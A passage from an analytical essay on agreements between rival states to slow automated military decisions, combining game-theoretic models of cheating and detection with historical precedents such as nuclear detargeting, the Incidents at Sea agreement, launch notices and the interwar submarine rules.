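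B could then offer A something else in return for restraint, such as trade or a concession elsewhere on the border. Schelling found that two sides would need such a side payment to agree to give up their warning systems if they differed enough in how likely they were to attack deliberately. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, so that the rival felt safer and made fewer mistakes.

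The side that needs the agreement less can also exploit the other. Jervis mentions that Charles de Gaulle got what he wanted from his partners in the European Common Market by threatening to break it up. A state that could easily do without a tempo limit might demand a new concession every year, and its partner might eventually prefer to have no limit.

### States outside the agreement

A might also face a third state, C, which has accepted no limit. If A's delay applies to all its batteries, A is slower against C as well. Suppose this reduces A's payoff from mutual restraint with B from 3 points a month to 1.5. Even with certain detection, the minimum δ then rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The United States and China each have this problem with Russia, and both must also consider smaller states with good drones.

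Schelling agreed that two rivals gain less from reacting more slowly when others might attack them, but he thought they would still gain something. He compared them to two armed watchmen in a building that burglars may enter. Each has reason to be quick with his gun, but both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot on sight.

A and B could apply the delay only to fire aimed at each other's territory. A's batteries could then respond to C at once, but keeping a fast mode for C would also shorten A's breakout time against B.

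C might also want A and B to fight. Schelling cites the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns on wars that a third party provokes by an act whose author is unclear. Cyber operations suit this tactic because C can attack A from computers in B, hoping that A will punish B.

### When a government cannot control its own side

A government may want to keep a limit that its own officers or suppliers then break. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint both countries had shown towards cities collapsed.

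Schelling thought that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly, especially in a crisis. A decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, and an officer acting on delegated authority may decide differently from the president or cabinet. As Jervis points out, governments also can't bind their successors, so a rival must allow for the possibility that the current leaders will change their minds or be replaced.

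Suppliers are a newer difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading the development of AI and may give less weight to national interests. Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with AI companies. A delay in a battery might therefore depend on a model from one company, a control system from another and settings chosen by an army unit. A contractor paid a bonus for faster reaction times might send out an update that shortened the delay, and the ministry might not notice.

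Grim punishment works badly when such mistakes happen. Suppose each side has a 2% chance every month of breaking the limit without its government's approval, and the other side always notices. The chance that both get through a year without a violation is 0.98^24, or about 62%. An agreement that both governments wanted to keep would therefore have about a 38% chance of ending in its first year. But the victim can't excuse every violation that looks like a mistake, because a government that cheats deliberately can blame a contractor.

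### Better detection

Better detection raises q, the chance of catching a month's cheating. If q rises from 10% to 50%, the minimum δ falls from 0.91 to 0.67. A further rise to 100% lowers the minimum only to 0.5, so the first improvements help most. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a state won't become aggressive later, though it can give warning.

If monitors report every fast reaction as a violation, they will catch more cheating but also cause more mistaken punishments. Axelrod warned that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for surprise and deception. That might happen if leaders trust their sensors so much that a rival can deceive them by fooling the sensors.

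### Resilience

Resilience mainly reduces T, because a rival gains little from a surprise that does little damage. An army can disperse its launchers and keep spare communication links, and a hospital or power company can keep copies of its data offline. If these measures cut T from 5 to 3.5 when only 10% of violations are detected, the minimum δ falls from 0.91 to 0.71. If T stayed at 5, the detection rate would have to rise from 10% to 40% to have the same effect.

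Resilience also raises S, the payoff of being slow alone. S doesn't appear in the condition for repeated play, which covers only whether a state would gain by cheating a rival that keeps the limit. S matters once a state doubts that its rival will keep the limit, as in the stag hunt.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described a similar approach to nuclear forces, in which each side would make its ability to retaliate more secure and less prone to accidents. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he wrote that a survivable force was perhaps the most important requirement. A state can start on this before its rival agrees, and the effort isn't wasted if the agreement fails. This makes resilience the most dependable of the remedies, though it costs money, and some things, such as a capital city, are hard to disperse.

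A state may even benefit from its rival's resilience. Around 1960, according to Jervis, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. The United States would be less able to threaten those missiles, but Soviet leaders would have less reason to launch in a hurry. But a state that is much harder to hurt than others may feel free to bully them. Jervis thinks cooperation is easiest when each side could survive being cheated but would still be much worse off in the long run if cooperation broke down.

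### Proportionate responses

A victim can also punish for a limited time and then return to restraint. If detection is certain, going fast for two months after each violation deters a state whose δ is at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 for permanent punishment. The two sides give up little deterrence and avoid losing the whole agreement over one faulty update.

Short punishments work less well when cheating is hard to detect. If only one violation in ten is detected and δ is 0.95, the punishment must last at least 15 months to cancel out the gain from cheating, which is long enough that it would feel permanent to most governments.

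B's response should also be slightly smaller than the violation. If ten of A's batteries fire early, B could remove the delay from eight of its own for a month. The smaller number leaves room for miscounting, so the dispute shrinks even if A treats part of the response as a new violation. B should announce beforehand what it will do and when it will stop, or A may think B is starting to abandon the limit altogether.

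### Narrow scope

A limit that covers only a few systems leaves less to gain from breaking it and fewer ways to break it by accident. It also interferes less with defence against outsiders. Jervis makes a similar argument for dividing a large deal into a series of small ones. Neither side can gain much by cheating once, and both risk losing all the gains from the rest of the series.

Suppose A and B divide their border into ten sectors, and B responds to any violation it detects by ending the limit along the whole border. Cheating in one sector gains A 0.2 points, a tenth of the usual amount. With a 10% chance of detection, the minimum δ for deterring this falls from 0.91 to 0.5. If A cheats in all ten sectors and detection in each is independent, B has about a 65% chance of noticing at least one violation, and the minimum δ is about 0.61.

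However, B gets this benefit only by punishing a small violation disproportionately. If B responded only in the sector where A had cheated, the gain and the loss would both be a tenth as large, and the minimum δ would still be 0.91. One compromise is to respond locally to a single violation and along the whole border to a pattern of violations.

### Permitted hedges

The parties can also let each other keep a hedge against betrayal. Each might leave 20 of its 200 batteries permanently fast, declare where they are and use them to protect the rest. If this raises S from 0 to 0.8 in the stag hunt, A needs to be only about 17% confident that B will keep the limit, down from 50%.

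A stricter limit can be more dangerous than a looser one. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* illustrates this with a cap on missiles. If each side may keep only a few, a surprise attack might destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles at once. A higher cap can leave enough missiles intact to retaliate, so neither side has much reason to strike first.

A hedge can also tempt its owner to attack. Twenty fast batteries within range of B's launchers might let A strike first with some success. They would also make it easier to convert the other 180, as any permitted fast mode would. Short-range interceptors would be a safer choice. If the hedge has to include weapons that can attack, it must be large enough to protect a state from betrayal but too small to make betrayal worthwhile. Where a surprise attack could do great damage, there may be no size that meets both conditions.

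## What happened to earlier restraint agreements between rivals?

Rival states do not seem to have agreed to limit the speed of automated decisions before. The closest precedent is a 1994 promise about a computer setting in nuclear missiles. Other agreements covered how ready bombers were to take off, how warships behaved when they met, and what a submarine had to do before it sank a merchant ship.

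### Missiles aimed at nothing

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer have targets. Under the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

Each side carried out the agreement by changing what its missiles' computers stored. Three of the four American missile types then held no target, according to *Mutual Detargeting*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. The older Minuteman III needed coordinates to work, so the Americans set it to a patch of open ocean. Russia put its missiles on what its officers called a "zero flight plan".

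In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair told the US Congress that detargeting meant little because Russian missiles still had their wartime targets in memory. The General Staff could re-aim all the missiles in silos within ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network, and the United States could re-aim its own just as fast.

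Blair estimated that the whole Russian process, from detecting an attack to launching in response, would take 15 minutes, including three or four for the leaders to decide. Re-aiming the missiles would take ten seconds, about 1% of that time, and officers could do it while the leaders were still deciding, so the pledge gave nobody more time to think.

The agreement did slightly more to limit the harm from an accidental launch, but only on the American side. An American missile launched by mistake would have landed in the ocean, while a Russian one, Blair said, would have switched back to its main wartime target at launch. His account rests on his own research, and he conceded that nobody could be sure what Russia had done, because the two presidents had not arranged any verification.

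The pledge seems to have had little effect on war planning. According to FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*, both countries went on preparing detailed strike plans against each other and kept close to 2,000 warheads ready to launch within minutes. Some observers had dismissed the pledge from the start as symbolic and unverifiable. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, a commentary of the time, reported their view but predicted far-reaching effects on the nuclear powers' war planning.

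The United States and China made a similar promise in June 1998. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) records in one sentence that neither country would target the strategic nuclear weapons it controlled at the other. China had earlier refused to agree unless the United States promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Clinton said he had not changed the American position on first use. According to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, Clinton also said the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. He was wrong, because a missile with no target can still launch by accident.

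Ten days after the announcement, a Pentagon briefing excerpted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* indicated that nobody had worked out any details. The United States had not aimed its missiles at any country since 1994, so it apparently had nothing to change.

Both pledges formally remain in place. In the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or any other state. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. None of the five seems to have withdrawn its pledge since then. But a government that re-aimed its missiles would have no reason to announce it, and its rivals would probably not find out,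 so the lack of withdrawals is poor evidence that anyone has kept the pledges.

### Bombers without their bombs

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each took some of their nuclear forces off alert without signing an agreement to do so. For decades, some American bombers had waited beside runways with nuclear weapons on board and their crews close by. In September, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush ordered them off alert and had their weapons put into storage. He also stood down the missiles that the United States was due to scrap under START, an arms reduction treaty from that summer. Mikhail Gorbachev responded in early October with similar orders for Soviet bombers and about 500 missiles. Each leader announced what he would do and watched what the other did.

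The stand-down put a physical delay on any nuclear attack by bombers. Ground crews would first have had to fetch the weapons and load them, which takes hours and involves activity at airfields that satellites can photograph. A rival therefore had a fair chance of noticing and could load its own bombers in response. The missiles were harder to check, because a satellite cannot see whether a missile under a closed lid is ready to fire. But both sides were about to destroy these missiles, and START allowed inspectors to confirm that they had done so.

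American bombers stayed off permanent alert for more than thirty years. The stand-down was a small concession, since the United States and Russia both kept missiles ready to launch, including some on submarines. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) proposed that the two countries stop keeping nuclear missiles constantly ready to fire, which they thought would greatly reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. The two countries did not go that far.

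Bush and Gorbachev also promised that autumn to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons and destroy some of them. Ford, who had until recently been the senior American official for arms control, wrote in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021) that the United States followed through and Russia did not. Russia has maintained that it made deep cuts. Without inspections, outsiders could not tell whether Russia had kept its promise.

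The two promises are useful to compare because the same leaders made them within the same few weeks. The promise that the other side could observe held up better, but visibility may not be the reason. Russia's conventional army collapsed in the 1990s, and Blair testified that Russian planners were compensating with nuclear weapons, including short-range ones. The short-range weapons became more valuable to Russia after it had promised to cut them, while bombers on alert did not.

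### Warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. The two navies' 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for these encounters. Ships must keep well clear of each other, but the agreement sets no minimum distance, so captains must judge how far is enough in a given sea. Ships may not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and aircraft may not fly mock attacks on ships. Each side must give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

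Compliance is easy to check because the victim of a breach sees it happen and usually photographs it. The navies exchange complaints through their attachés, and their delegations meet once a year to review the incidents. These meetings are mostly private and between naval officers, which makes it easier to admit a mistake. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice.

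American naval officers and scholars have generally credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, but the size of its effect is hard to determine. The number of incidents depends on how many ships meet and on what each navy decides to record, and relations between the two countries were improving in 1972 anyway.

The rules also have not stopped deliberate harassment. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew very low and close past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Nobody fired in either case, but the crews were human and had time to see that the other side was sending a signal rather than attacking.

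The United States and China made a weaker arrangement in 1998, when their armed forces began annual meetings on safety at sea and in the air. The agreement provided for consultation but did not list forbidden moves, although the White House said the aim was to avoid incidents at sea. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, when it also suspended its hotline with Washington, and the meetings resumed only in 2024. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies kept up their reviews through most of the early 1980s, when relations were bad.

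### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The hotline set up in 1963 carried typed text, which was quick but still gave each leader time to think before replying. Operators at both ends have exchanged regular test messages, so they would soon notice if the line were broken or abandoned.

The two countries have extended the system several times. In 1987 they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and in 2013 they agreed to use the centres for communicating about cyber crises too, as War on the Rocks recounts. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline for a purpose its founders had not foreseen, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning did not require Putin to do anything. A hotline lasts partly because it restrains neither side.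 The same is true of the US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, agreed in 2026, which helps it last but means it does not limit what either country does.

A slightly more demanding agreement, in place since 1988, requires the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. Both countries have satellites that detect launches, so each would see a breach by the other within minutes.

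If the people who watch the warning screens know about a missile test in advance, they can track the missile calmly and are less likely to mistake it for an attack, as the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). Advance notice therefore removes one reason for a hurried decision without slowing any weapon.

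Advance notice of a launch has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Moscow in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. Their alarm led to an emergency conference that included the Russian president and, according to Blair, activated the "nuclear suitcases" from which leaders can authorise a launch. The 1988 agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket, but an American notice could have failed to reach the crews in the same way.

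### What remains after New START

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped warheads and launchers and required extensive reporting and verification, according to *New START Expiry* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but both countries said they would keep to the main limits until the treaty ended, so for three years they relied only on reciprocity and intelligence.

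Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump praised the idea, but Washington never formally replied, TASS reported. Less than a week after the limits expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, was asked whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the old limits, and he replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

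Mukhatzhanov (2026) wrote that by April the two countries had no nuclear arms control agreement in force and were not seriously discussing a new one. Croucher contrasts the dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen in November with the two actual centres that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed in 1987.

The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the launch notices do not legally depend on New START. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. Korotchenko nevertheless called for the notices to continue on the day New START expired, and described them as a requirement of that treaty. The obligation should still apply now that the treaty has expired, but it only helps if both governments honour it.

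Verification did not preserve the larger treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, citing Russian violations, the INF Treaty in 2019. Inspections and satellites can show a government that its rival is cheating, but they cannot make either government want to remain in the treaty.

### Surfacing before sinking

The submarine rules of the 1930s come closest to a required pause before a lethal action in wartime. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before taking its passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule did not apply to ships that refused to stop or resisted a search. Many more states, including Germany, accepted it through a protocol in 1936.

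Breaches were easy to detect, because a ship had been sunk without warning and survivors could often report it. But complying was dangerous for a submarine, which relied on hiding. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and a merchant ship could ram it, fire a concealed gun or radio its position. It also had no room to take a ship's passengers aboard.

The rule against sinking merchant ships without warning began to fail on the first day of the war between Britain and Germany, in September 1939, when a German submarine sank the passenger liner Athenia. The submarine's captain had orders to follow the rules but seems to have mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships, Germany loosened its orders in stages, and by the second half of 1940 German submarines were sinking ships without warning in a wide area around Britain.

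The United States had gone to war in 1917 partly because Germany was waging unrestricted submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Naval planners had considered the step in the preceding months, and the submarines needed no new equipment, so the Navy could abandon restraint in about the time it took to send a radio message.

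Japan had not yet begun a campaign against American merchant ships, so the order was not retaliation in kind. But Japan had just attacked without warning, and navies in the Atlantic had already stopped following the rule. The military gain was also very large, since Japan was an island that imported most of its oil, and American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on this, citing among other things what the British and American navies had done.

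### Which agreements lasted?

| Agreement | Could the rival see a breach? | Cost of complying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | No | Almost none | In place on paper, compliance unknown |
| Bombers off alert, 1991 | Mostly | Low | The United States complied for over thirty years |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Barely | High for Russia | The United States accuses Russia of breaking it |
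| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Low | Still in force, with some serious breaches |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Almost none | Both sides extended it |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes | Low | Outlived New START, at least legally |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | High | Collapsed in war |

How well these agreements have held up is most closely related to how much they demanded of the parties. The two that demanded a lot are in the worst condition, and Lamberth and Scharre find the same pattern in a longer list of cases. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to limit the speed of automated decisions, because such a limit would demand a lot of armed forces that regard speed as decisive.

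Being able to see breaches helps an agreement hold only if the victim can respond to them. The ban on poison gas shows this best, because it applied in the same war as the submarine rules. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Gas was also of limited use against an army that had masks and gas of its own. Britain and Germany never used it against each other on the battlefield, although Japan used it in China, which could not retaliate with gas. The submarine rules lacked this balance in the Pacific, because Japan could do far less damage to American trade than the United States could do to Japanese trade.

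The evidence on clear lines is more mixed. Lamberth and Scharre argue that complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Gas and submarines fit that pattern. But the phrase "well clear" is vague, and the nuclear treaties were very complicated. Those agreements applied in peacetime, when the two parties could meet and argue about what a clause meant. Crews in a battle cannot do that, so a limit meant to hold during fighting probably needs a simpler line than one for peacetime patrols.

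A third country can undo restraint that the first two would have liked to keep. At a naval conference in 1927, the United States and Britain could not agree on cruiser limits, partly because each was thinking about Japan. After Japan left the London talks in 1936, the remaining limits bound countries that, as Ford observes, no longer particularly feared each other.

There are only seven cases here, and four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases were chosen because they resemble a tempo limit, and they are mostly American and Soviet. Lists like this rarely include talks that produced no agreement, such as those of 1927, which makes agreement look easier than it is. Causes are also hard to separate. The stand-down of 1991 may have lasted because bombers are easy to watch, or because the Cold War had ended.

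The most serious gap in the evidence is that only the submarine rules were tested by war between their own parties. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so nobody knows how long their captains would have kept well clear of each other's ships once fighting began.
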